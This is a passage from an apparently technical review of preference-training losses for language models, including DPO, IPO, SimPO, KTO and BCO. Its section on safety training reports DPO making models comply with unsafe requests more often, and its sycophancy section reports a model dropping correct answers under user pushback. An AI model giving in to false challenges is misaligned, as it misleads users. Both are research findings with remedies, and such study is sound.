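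IPO's fixed target also has drawbacks. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that using the same target for every pair strengthens the training signal on close calls and weakens it on obvious ones. Like DPO, IPO also depends on a good reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy can reach zero IPO loss and still rank a pair wrongly. For example, if the reference model makes the rejected response 20 times as likely as the chosen one and beta is 0.5, meeting the target improves the chosen response's odds by a factor of only 2.7, so the rejected response is still about seven times as likely.

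Label smoothing is a smaller change, which keeps DPO's loss but assumes that some labels are wrong. Developers pick an error rate ε and, writing m for the margin, minimise

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)\big].$$

Label smoothing counts each pair mostly as labelled and slightly as if the label were reversed. The loss is lowest when σ(m) = 1 − ε, where m is the margin and ε is the assumed error rate, so an error rate of 10% gives a target margin of 2.2. Christiano and colleagues allowed for raters who answer at random in a reward model for the same purpose. For a single pair, IPO's target of one half is equivalent to assuming an error rate of 38%, which makes IPO much more cautious than label smoothing with a typical ε. Label smoothing applies one error rate to every pair, so it cannot identify which labels are wrong.

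### Length

The implicit reward sums one term per token in the response. If training makes every token 2% more probable than it was under the reference model, then with a beta of 0.1 the implicit reward rises by 0.2 for a 100-token response and by 0.8 for a 400-token response. If the chosen responses in a dataset tend to be longer, small changes spread over many tokens can widen the margin with little improvement in quality, and the model may learn to write longer answers. Such datasets are common because, as Stiennon and colleagues found with summaries, people often prefer the longer response.

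Length-normalised DPO divides each implicit reward by the number of tokens in the response. A 2% increase in every token's probability then adds the same amount to the reward of a long response as to that of a short one. The idea is as old as DPO, since RRHF already used log-probabilities divided by length, according to Liu and colleagues' survey of DPO. The Tulu 3 team used length-normalised DPO with a beta of 5, which is much larger than the more usual 0.1, but dividing by length reduces it to 0.0125 per token for a 400-token response.

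Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, went further and removed the reference model as well. Their loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right],$$

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response. The score is now β times the average log-probability per token, which Meng and colleagues consider closer to how a model generates text. Dropping the reference model also saves memory and computation. The constant γ is a lead that the chosen response has to exceed before the pair's weight in training falls below one half. Unlike IPO's target it sets no upper limit, and the loss keeps falling as the lead grows.

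Because SimPO has no reference model, its loss doesn't penalise moving away from the starting model, and only a low learning rate and a short training run keep the policy close to it. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) also does without a reference model, by adding a small odds-ratio penalty on the rejected response to ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

### Likelihood displacement

The margin between the chosen and rejected responses can grow even when the chosen response becomes less likely. Suppose both responses in a pair start with a log-probability of −10, and training lowers the chosen response to −12 and the rejected one to −18. The loss has fallen, but the model is now about seven times less likely to produce the response that people preferred. The lost probability has to go to other responses, which may not appear anywhere in the data.

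Several groups noticed that chosen responses often lose probability during DPO. They blamed limited model capacity, interactions between many training examples or tokens, or the supervised training stage before DPO. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this effect likelihood displacement and shows that it does not depend on any of these.

Each prompt in the experiments contains a statement and asks the model to say in one token whether it agrees. The model first received brief supervised training on the chosen tokens, then DPO training on a single prompt with a single pair of tokens. The table gives the probability of the chosen token before DPO and at its lowest point during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

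| Model | Chosen / rejected | Probability of chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes / No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | another form of "no"; "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other forms of "no"; "yes", "yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
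| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other forms of "sure"; "maybe", "no", "never" |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability moved to harmless variants of the chosen token, such as the same word with a space in front. When the tokens had similar meanings, much of it moved to words that meant the opposite. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to answer "Yes". The same thing happened without the supervised stage, and also with IPO. The IPO result fits an observation in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) that IPO controls the ratio between the two responses' probabilities but not how far each probability moves from its value under the reference model.

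This happens because of how a language model scores tokens. A token's score is the inner product of its own vector and a vector representing the text so far. A DPO update moves the text vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two token vectors are similar, they mostly cancel, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the chosen token.

An invented example with one dimension shows the effect. Let the token vectors be 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never", with negative numbers standing for negation. Training on a preference for "No" over "Never" moves the text vector by −1 − (−2) = +1. This adds 1 to the score of "Yes" and takes 1 from "No" and 2 from "Never". If the probabilities of "Yes", "No" and "Never" were 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, they become 0.46, 0.53 and 0.01. "No" has gone from 17 times as likely as "Never" to 46 times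 as likely, as the loss requires, but its own probability has fallen and "Yes" has gained most. In a model with a separate adjustable number for each response, by contrast, an update on a pair always makes the chosen response more likely.

For longer responses, the vectors that the model computes at each position matter too. Razin and colleagues summarised their analysis in a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

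$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2,$$

where H_w and H_l are the sums of these vectors over the chosen and rejected responses. A higher score means more similar responses and, according to the theory, more displacement. The derivation simplifies a good deal. It treats the vectors as free parameters and sets a number of coefficients to one.

The score nevertheless predicted displacement well. The researchers took sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of model responses rated by GPT-4. The sets ranged from the lowest CHES scores in the dataset to the highest. They trained three models on each set. In all three, sets with higher scores produced larger falls in the probability of the chosen responses, and the lowest-scoring sets produced a rise. Two other measures, including the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict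 the falls.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, blame a different mechanism for DPO's tendency to overrate responses outside the data. If the chosen response is ten times as probable as the rejected one, the DPO loss is ten times as sensitive to a change in the rejected response's probability as to the same change in the chosen one's. They propose reweighting the two responses to correct this imbalance. However, their analysis assumes that updates to different responses barely affect each other. If so, an update on a single pair raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's equally, so the chosen response must become more likely. The imbalance may make training less stable, but it cannot explain displacement on a single pair, whereas similarity between the responses can.

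### Displacement in safety training

Displacement is often harmless. DPO has improved many models despite it, and Razin and colleagues accept that the displaced probability may usually go to responses about as good as the chosen one. They looked for harm in safety training, where good responses are easy to tell from bad ones.

In one experiment, researchers used DPO to try to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, refuse more of them. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred to non-refusals, and a reward model chose between responses with the same label. Training on these pairs made both models refuse less often. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%,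 and the rates fell similarly on held-out prompts.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. The two refusals were similar, like "No" and "Never", so lowering the probability of one also lowered that of the other, and the models began to comply with the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues would have discarded most such pairs as ties.

The proposed remedy is to filter the data. A length-adjusted CHES score takes only one pass of the model over the dataset to compute, and is high for pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals. Training on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding a supervised term for the chosen response also stopped refusal rates from falling, but raised them less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept, so the filter has to discard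 at least 85% of the data. That may be acceptable when the model can easily generate its own pairs, but is much less so when people have labelled each one.

### Changing the loss to prevent displacement

Two newer methods keep all the data and change the loss. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor f slightly below 1:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - f\,\hat r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

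Giving the rejected response a smaller weight than the chosen one weakens the downward push on the rejected response. It also breaks part of DPO's derivation, because the normalising constant Z(x) no longer cancels when the weights are unequal. The loss leaves Z(x) out anyway.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues calculated how one update with this loss differs from one DPO update. When raising the probability of one response also tends to raise that of the other, a factor f below 1 leaves the chosen response more likely than DPO would. This was the case for 71.4% of the UltraFeedback test pairs. The margin between the two responses is usually smaller, however, and both effects grow in proportion to 1 − f. They therefore recommend a factor just below 1. A factor of 1.05 soon made Llama 3 8B produce unreadable text.

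With f at 0.95, the model's perplexity on chosen responses from the test set was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO, so it gave each token of those responses a typical probability of about 22%, against 5% for DPO. Displacement was therefore much smaller, but the effect on answer quality is less clear. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions that a language model grades out of 10, Llama 3 8B scored 6.44 with this factor and 6.51 with ordinary DPO. Seven of the 16 settings tested beat DPO on Llama 3, and three did on Qwen 2 7B. The best scores were 6.74 for Llama 3 and 7.04 for Qwen 2, which scored 6.88 with DPO. With so many settings and such small differences, some of these wins are probably due to chance.

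*SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) adds explicit terms for the probabilities that DPO leaves unconstrained. Its loss has three parts and uses no reference model. The first is a supervised term that raises the probability of the chosen response. The second penalises very low probabilities for tokens in the rejected response, because even a bad answer contains good grammar and often some sound reasoning. The third widens the gap between the two responses until it reaches a fixed size and then has no further effect, whereas DPO keeps rewarding larger gaps.

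They trained three small models on UltraFeedback with each method. Arena-Hard, the second benchmark in the table, compares a model's answers to difficult prompts with a baseline model's answers.

| Model | Benchmark | Supervised only | DPO | SimPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | MT-Bench | 4.56 | 4.92 | 4.22 | 5.49 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Arena-Hard | 7.5 | 11.1 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | MT-Bench | 5.40 | 5.30 | 5.72 | 5.93 |
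| Qwen3-4B | Arena-Hard | 32.1 | 39.0 | 25.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma3-4B | MT-Bench | 4.71 | 5.15 | 5.03 | 6.15 |
| Gemma3-4B | Arena-Hard | 7.6 | 11.8 | 0.7 | 13.1 |

SLIME had the best MT-Bench score for every model. On Arena-Hard, DPO scored higher than SLIME for Llama3.2-3B, but all three differences between the two methods were within the margins of error. When Afanasyev and Iov removed one part of the loss at a time on Gemma3-4B, removing the supervised term had the largest effect, lowering the MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.21.

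The SLIME paper attributes SimPO's poor results, such as its fall to 0.7 on Arena-Hard, to a drop in the probability of chosen responses. This is plausible, but the paper infers it from benchmark scores and did not track the probabilities. It also ran each method with only one group of settings, and its SimPO results contrast with Meng and colleagues' finding that SimPO does better than DPO. DPO's results depend heavily on its settings, so poor tuning could explain part of the gap. SLIME itself has seven settings to choose.

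### Sycophancy from neutral data

Training on differences can also change behaviour that the data do not cover. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo-3-7B, an open model with a released checkpoint from each stage of training. They asked it 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer with one of 11 replies, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that an expert disagrees. The model abandoned its correct answer 12.5% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 31.6% after DPO, and 33.0% after the final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

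The increase depends on the type of challenge. When the user named a specific wrong option, the model gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% afterwards. The rate was already so high that DPO could hardly have raised it.

Nothing in the preference data obviously taught this behaviour. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn. In 11 examples a user corrected a fact, and both responses in each did what the user asked. A language model rated every pair, labelling 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones as agreeing with the user's stated views. When only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, it was the chosen response 10.6% of the time.

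Blank and colleagues instead trace the behaviour to the models that wrote the responses. In about half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The implicit reward that best predicts these labels is the log of the ratio between the larger model's probability of writing a response and the smaller model's. Any difference between the two models' habits can affect that ratio, even if it has nothing to do with quality. In the same test, Qwen3-32B gave in 13.6% of the time, while Qwen3-0.6B gave in 0.6% of the time. OLMo may therefore have learned to move towards the larger model's habits and away from the smaller one's, including in conversations unlike the training data.

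Several controls support this account. Training only on the pairs from these two models produced a rate of 38.1%, nearly three times that of the larger model, so the trained model had exaggerated the difference between the two rather than copied the larger one. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels lowered the rate to 0.6%. The swap also damaged the model more generally, cutting its accuracy on the full question set from 57.7% to 39.3%, partly because many answers were too long to score.

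Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the student's rate. Larger models usually gave in more often, which makes it hard to separate the effect of sycophancy from that of general ability. In the OLMo-2 family, however, the 7-billion-parameter model gave in more often than the 32-billion-parameter one. The student's rate rose to 17.9% when the smaller model supplied the chosen responses and stayed at 11.9% when the larger one did. The effect is small, but it follows the teachers' sycophancy rather than their size.

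Supervised training on the chosen responses alone raised the rate to 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. The contrast with the rejected responses therefore seems to account for much of the effect. Changing the loss did not help. Six alternatives, including SimPO, ORPO and KTO (which was designed for single labels), ended between 32.4% and 44.5%.

The researchers also tried filtering the data. They compared the model's internal activations on each pair with the change that DPO had caused, then removed up to 60,000 of the closest matches from the roughly 260,000 pairs. This did not reduce sycophancy, although the same technique had removed most of a different unwanted behaviour in earlier work. Training on a random 75,000 of the pairs from the two Qwen models was enough to produce a sycophancy rate of 31.1%. The signal is apparently spread thinly over the whole dataset rather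 than concentrated in a small group of bad examples.

The source of the responses did make a difference. Tulu 3's original preference data came from a large pool of models, with GPT choosing between their responses, and the 8-billion-parameter model's rate of giving in on factual questions fell from 11.4% to 7.0% during DPO. When Blank and colleagues kept the same prompts but replaced the responses with ones from the two Qwen models, the rate rose to 27.0%. They recommend taking chosen and rejected responses from models with similar levels of sycophancy, or from a broad mixture. They tested only this form of sycophancy, in students with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results may differ for other habits and larger models.

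## The case for labelling single responses as good or bad

Outside labelling projects, people rarely compare two responses to the same prompt. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, note that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all ask users for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down instead. A developer who can train on such labels does not have to pay for comparisons, and can also use labels from other sources, such as a safety filter or a program's test suite.

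A preference pair doesn't show when both responses are bad, and the HelpSteer2 dataset gives an idea of how often this happens. It has two responses to each prompt, each rated for helpfulness on a five-point scale. Jung and colleagues counted the top rating as a thumbs-up and every other rating as a thumbs-down, and dropped pairs with equal ratings. Of the remaining 14,442 responses, 38.65% had a thumbs-up. No pair could have two thumbs-up, so about 23% of the 7,221 pairs had none. The threshold is strict, and some of the responses in those pairs were probably usable. DPO still favours the better response in each of these pairs, while single labels count against both.

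DPO's theory has the same gap, because it treats reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a constant for each prompt. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove that two such functions can still imply that people value the same response by different amounts, provided the standard people judge against stays fixed.

### Kahneman-Tversky optimisation

Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) to train a policy on single labels. In terms of DPO's implicit reward r̂, the loss is

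$$L_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y) - \beta z_0\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is good,} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta z_0 - \hat r(x,y)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad,} \end{cases}$$

with

$$z_0 = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The constants λ_D and λ_U are the weights of good ("desirable") and bad ("undesirable") responses, and λ_y is whichever applies. The value v increases as a good response's implicit reward rises above the reference point βz₀, or as a bad response's reward falls below it. Since σ levels off at both ends, the loss for one example lies between zero and its weight.

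The reference point βz₀ is therefore the average implicit reward of the policy's current responses. KTO compares each response with this average, whereas DPO compares it with one rejected response. Suppose both weights are 1 and a good response has an implicit reward of 2. If the reference point is 0.5, the loss is 0.18. If training has also made many other responses more likely, raising the reference point to 1.5, the loss is 0.38. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this increase forces the policy to learn exactly what makes a response good. However, training treats z₀ as a constant when it computes the gradient, so the reference point affects only how strongly each example counts.

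Calculating z₀ exactly would require sampling from the policy, which is slow. KTO instead estimates it by pairing each prompt in a batch with the response to the next prompt, averaging the log-probability ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replacing a negative average with zero. Using each prompt's own response would give a poor estimate because people have often picked those responses for being unusually good or bad. All the examples in the batch share the estimate, which is biased but takes only one extra pass through the model. After supervised fine-tuning on the same good responses, the estimate soon approaches zero, so developers can skip it.

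KTO scales each update by σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), where d is the difference between a response's implicit reward and the reference point. This factor is 0.25 when d is 0, and 0.018 when d is 4 or −4. KTO therefore learns little from examples that the policy already handles well, as DPO does, but unlike DPO it also learns little from those that the policy gets most wrong. This limits the damage from mislabelled examples, but Ethayarajh and colleagues accept that it can also make KTO neglect difficult examples that are correctly labelled. They suggest a lower beta and more passes over the data if that happens.

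The two weights handle class imbalance. With n_D good examples and n_U bad ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping λ_D n_D / (λ_U n_U) between 1 and 1.5. If there are ten bad examples for every good one, λ_U can stay at 1 with λ_D set between 10 and 15. For tasks where avoiding harm matters most, such as preventing toxic output, they suggest giving the bad examples more total weight than the good ones.

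### What KTO takes from prospect theory

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory to explain why people faced with gambles do not simply maximise their expected winnings. From experiments with sums of money, they proposed in 1992 that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. If the outcome is above or below that point by an amount g, its value is

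$$v_{\text{gain}}(g) = g^{\alpha}, \qquad v_{\text{loss}}(g) = -\lambda\, g^{\alpha}.$$

The median α was 0.88, so each additional dollar mattered a little less than the one before. The median λ was 2.25, which means people were loss-averse, and it took a gain of about $250 to make up for a loss of $100.

KTO keeps prospect theory's reference point and the diminishing sensitivity on either side of it. It replaces the theory's power function, which makes training numerically unstable, with the logistic function. It also leaves out the theory's account of how people distort probabilities, because users never see a model's full distribution over responses.

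KTO includes loss aversion only in a loose sense. Kahneman and Tversky applied the larger weight to any outcome below the reference point. KTO's weights depend on the label, so a good response has the same weight whether its implicit reward is above or below the reference point. The default weights are equal, and the recommended range favours good examples, which is the reverse of loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues also think people almost certainly do not value text as they value money. Prospect theory inspired the shape of the loss, but evidence that the loss works has to come from training.

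### Binary classifier optimisation

Jung and colleagues arrived at a similar method without a theory of human value. Their binary classifier optimisation (BCO) trains the policy to tell good responses from bad ones. A binary classifier produces a number, the logit, which σ turns into a probability. In BCO, the logit is the implicit reward minus a constant δ, called the reward shift, and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy:

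$$L_{\mathrm{BCO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\big[\log \sigma(\hat r(x,y) - \delta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\big[\log \sigma(\delta - \hat r(x,y))\big].$$

Jung and colleagues proved that this loss is always greater than DPO's. For a chosen and a rejected response, let a = r̂(x, y_w) − δ and b = δ − r̂(x, y_l). Their sum is the margin, whatever δ is, so the DPO loss is log(1 + e^(−(a+b))). The cross-entropy for the two responses is

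$$\log\big[(1 + e^{-a})(1 + e^{-b})\big] = \log\big(1 + e^{-(a+b)} + e^{-a} + e^{-b}\big).$$

The last two terms are positive, so reducing the cross-entropy lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. Each response has its own factor on the left-hand side, so training doesn't require information about which responses are paired. The last two terms are smallest when a and b are equal, which happens when δ is halfway between the two implicit rewards.

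Suppose the implicit rewards are 3 for the chosen response and 1 for the rejected one. The DPO loss is 0.127. Without a shift, the chosen response contributes 0.049 to the cross-entropy and the rejected one contributes 1.313, because a classifier with its threshold at zero labels a response with a reward of 1 as good. The total is 1.362. Subtracting a shift of 2 from each reward makes each contribution 0.313 and reduces the total to 0.627. Even with this shift, which is the best one for this pair, the cross-entropy is about five times the DPO loss that it bounds from above. Jung and colleagues note that minimising an upper bound does not always minimise the quantity it bounds.

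In practice, BCO uses one shift for the whole dataset, a running estimate of the midpoint between the average rewards of the good and bad examples. One difference from KTO is that BCO gives much more weight to the model's worst mistakes. When a good response's implicit reward is 4 below the reference point, the gradient factor is 0.98 in BCO and 0.018 in KTO.

The other difference is that KTO's reference point cannot go below zero. As a policy moves away from the reference model, the average implicit reward of responses typical of that model becomes negative, and BCO's shift can become negative with it. When Jung and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, KTO's reference point soon fell to zero, and its policy stayed much closer to the reference model than DPO's or BCO's. They attribute this to the floor at zero, but the learning rate may also have contributed. They trained all the methods at a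 rate usual for DPO, and Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend starting KTO at ten times that rate.

### The early experiments

Ethayarajh and colleagues first tried a much cruder method. They adapted PPO to a fixed dataset and replaced the reward model's scores with +1 for every chosen response and −1 for every rejected one. They tested it on seven Pythia and Llama models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, using three public preference datasets. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' responses with those that supervised fine-tuning would have used as targets. The method did as well as DPO for every model except the largest. However, DPO hardly improved on supervised fine-tuning for models of up to 7 billion parameters, so matching it there was not difficult.

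KTO did about as well as DPO at every model size when both followed supervised fine-tuning. Without that stage, KTO did better on the three Llama models, and the difference was statistically significant for two of them. DPO models trained without supervised fine-tuning tended to ramble and invent whole conversations.

A second set of experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Zephyr, on UltraFeedback. GSM8K tests mathematics, BIG-Bench Hard tests reasoning and MMLU tests knowledge. AlpacaEval 2 measures the percentage of comparisons that the model's answers win, as judged by a language model.

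| Method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 57.2 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 58.0 | 11.6 |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 | 58.5 | 12.1 |
| KTO with log σ instead of σ | 42.5 | 43.2 | 58.3 | 7.4 |

KTO's advantage was large in mathematics and reasoning and negligible in knowledge. On TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test, it scored lower than DPO, 31.2 to 36.5. The variant in the last row of the table, whose loss is close to BCO's except for the reference point, lost most of KTO's gains. But Jung and colleagues found BCO better than KTO, so it remains unclear whether giving little or no weight to the worst mistakes helps or hurts.

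KTO also worked well when good and bad examples were imbalanced. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the good examples for Llama-7B and raised λ_D to 13.33 to compensate, and KTO still did better than DPO trained on all the pairs. They then trained Mistral-7B with KTO on OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations written by volunteers, keeping only one response per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. The model won 63.1% of comparisons with the dataset's own responses, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all the data and 60.0% for DPO. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, and the margins of error overlap. Human raters judged only the two models trained on all the data and found a larger gap, with KTO winning 72.9% of its 214 comparisons and DPO winning 62.1% of its 214.

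These tests provide more evidence about the loss than about the feedback. The researchers made their labels by splitting preference pairs, marking each chosen response good and each rejected one bad, which they call a naive assumption. A "bad" response was one that had lost to another response to the same prompt, and its label still reflected that comparison after the other response was discarded from the training data.

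Jung and colleagues' experiments with HelpSteer2 are closer to training on real single labels, because each response had its own rating. With GPT-4o as the judge, BCO beat DPO on all four base models, which had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, while KTO beat DPO only on the two smaller ones. On UltraFeedback and Capybara, where the labels came from split pairs, BCO roughly matched DPO and KTO usually did worse. The HelpSteer2 result fits the idea that ratings contain information that pairs lose. It is less reliable as a comparison of BCO with KTO, because Jung and colleagues report correcting for imbalance by giving KTO's extra weight to the thumbs-down examples, which were already the majority. Unless this is a slip in the text, it is the opposite of what Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend.

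On chat benchmarks, BCO's lead was small. After training on HelpSteer2, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 31.4 on Arena-Hard with BCO, 29.5 with DPO and 27.8 with KTO. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the scores were 50.6, 47.8 and 47.8. The margins of error are about two points either way. In the experiments with split pairs, BCO also produced the longest responses, and longer responses were associated with higher win rates, so length may explain some of its success there.

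### Code, personalisation and diffusion language models

Later work has labelled single responses in tasks where pairs are hard to obtain or give developers too little information. In programming, a program can pass or fail a test suite without being compared to another, but a fail label penalises the whole program even if only one function is wrong. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore labels each function as well. A large model splits a reference solution into functions and writes tests for them. The model being trained then fills in the function bodies, and KTO's loss applies both to the whole program and to each function that has valid tests.

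The labels located faults well. Replacing the functions marked bad with reference versions repaired 74.9% of failing programs, compared with 32.9% when the same number of functions were chosen at random. The effect on the trained models was modest. On the hard version of BigCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B solved 10.1% of the problems before training, 11.5% after either DPO or ordinary KTO, and 12.8% with function labels. The paper reports the increase from 11.5% to 12.8% as a relative improvement of 11.3%, but it amounts to two more problems out of 148. All three models tested showed gains.

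Some of the most useful examples were programs that passed the original tests even though one of their functions failed its own tests. When Nechnech and colleagues left out these conflicting labels, most of the benefit disappeared. Training on labels from GPT-5.4 mini gave worse results than training on labels from the tests. The model recognised 94.1% of the failing functions but accepted only 52.2% of the working ones.

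Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, used single labels to train a model to imitate an individual's writing. A user's history contains reviews or headlines that the user wrote, but no rejected alternatives. Ma, Zhao and colleagues therefore marked the user's own texts as good and other people's as bad. Training directly on these labels mostly did worse than supervised fine-tuning on the user's history. On review writing, the overlap with the words the user had written was 0.319 for supervised fine-tuning, 0.298 for KTO and 0.315 for BCO.

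The problem was that other people's texts are not really bad. They share vocabulary, conventions and knowledge of the task with the user's own, and training was suppressing those too. Ma, Zhao and colleagues corrected for this with a method for learning from positive and unlabelled examples. They treat the other texts as a mixture and subtract an estimate of the part that the user would also have liked:

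$$L = L^{+}_{\text{user}} + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\max\big(0,\; L^{-}_{\text{others}} - \alpha\,L^{-}_{\text{user}}\big).$$

Here L⁺ is BCO's loss with the texts marked good, L⁻ is the loss with the same texts marked bad, and α is the estimated overlap between the user and everyone else. The score on reviews rose to 0.353, and the method had the best result on nine of the ten measures across five writing tasks.

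The same work describes a problem with imbalance that weights alone do not solve. Suppose good examples have an average implicit reward of 2 and bad ones −2. The reference point should be 0, but with nine bad examples for each good one, the batch average is −1.6, close to the average for bad examples. Keeping a separate running average for each class and taking the midpoint prevents this drift. Without that correction and with little user data, the method could do worse than supervised fine-tuning.

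Diffusion language models fill in masked tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right, and nobody can calculate the exact probability of a response. Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, replaced each log-probability in KTO with a lower bound estimated from random maskings, and used the batch's average reward as the reference point. Diffusion-KTO had already adapted the method to image generators. The trained version of LLaDA-8B beat the original in 65.9% of comparisons on one dataset and 62.3% on another. Removing the reference point lowered the win rate by 5 to 9 percentage points. Losing good examples did much more harm than losing bad ones, which agrees with Ethayarajh and colleagues' advice to weight good examples at least as heavily. Jindal and colleagues did not train the model with DPO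 on the same data, so the experiment shows that single labels work for such models but doesn't test whether they work better than pairs.

### Prompt difficulty and the rater's standard

None of these experiments used clicks from a deployed chatbot, and Jung and colleagues name the lack of such data as their main limitation. A real user's label depends not only on the response but also on how hard the prompt was and how demanding the user was. This problem is hard to see in split pairs, because both responses answer the same prompt and are usually rated by the same person.

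Suppose a rater approves of a response with probability σ(r(x, y) − c), where c is the rater's standard. A strict user has a high c and marks down answers that others would approve. Prompts also differ in this way: almost any answer to a request for a synonym will do, while most attempts at a difficult proof are wrong. When one person compares two responses to the same prompt, c cancels, just as the normalising constant does in DPO, but it stays in the data when different people label responses to different prompts.

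BCO's bound shows how this affects training. The loss has a separate term for each response, so it is also an upper bound on the DPO loss for a good response to one prompt and a bad response to another. The earlier pair had implicit rewards of 3 and 1. If a second prompt's good and bad responses have rewards of −1 and −3, DPO's loss is 0.127 for each pair. The shift is now 0, halfway between the average good reward of 1 and the average bad reward of −1, and BCO's loss is 1.362 for each pair. Nearly all of that loss comes from the bad response with a reward of 1 and the good response with a reward of −1. Both prompts already have their responses in the right order, but training with BCO still pushes the reward of every good response above that of every bad one. In principle, KTO's reference point varies by prompt, but the usual estimate is the same for the whole batch, so KTO has the same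 problem.

Supporters of single labels can reply that much of this is noise. If strict users and hard prompts are as common among good responses as among bad ones, a larger dataset will average out their effects, and single labels are cheap enough to collect in bulk. More data will not help if the bias is systematic, as it was when Ma, Zhao and colleagues counted everyone else's writing as bad. A low label on a hard prompt may also be useful. If all the labelled attempts at a proof are wrong, lowering their probability raises that of answers nobody has labelled, some of which may be right. DPO would raise the best of the wrong answers relative to the others.

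KTO's small updates for badly misjudged examples offer some protection against inconsistent labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues also proved that KTO and DPO can lead to different results when people disagree. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B, and the reference model makes B twice as likely. Both methods raise A relative to B, but DPO stops when its margin matches the 60% majority. With a beta of 1, its optimal policy still produces B more often, with a probability of 57%. KTO with equal weights keeps raising A past that point, which is an advantage if the other 40% made mistakes but a disadvantage if they wanted something different.

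### When each kind of feedback should win

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO when the feedback is already binary, especially if good and bad examples are unequal in number. For paired data, they expect DPO to do better if the preferences are consistent and have little noise, and KTO to do better otherwise. They think most public datasets are noisy enough to favour KTO.

Single labels should work best when the same standard applies to every prompt, as with software tests, and when the model still fails often enough for the distinction between good and bad to be useful. Paired comparisons should work better when quality depends on taste or when raters have very different standards. They should also gain an advantage as the model improves. If users approve of 95% of its answers, single labels can still identify the failures, but only comparisons can show which of the approved answers are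 better.

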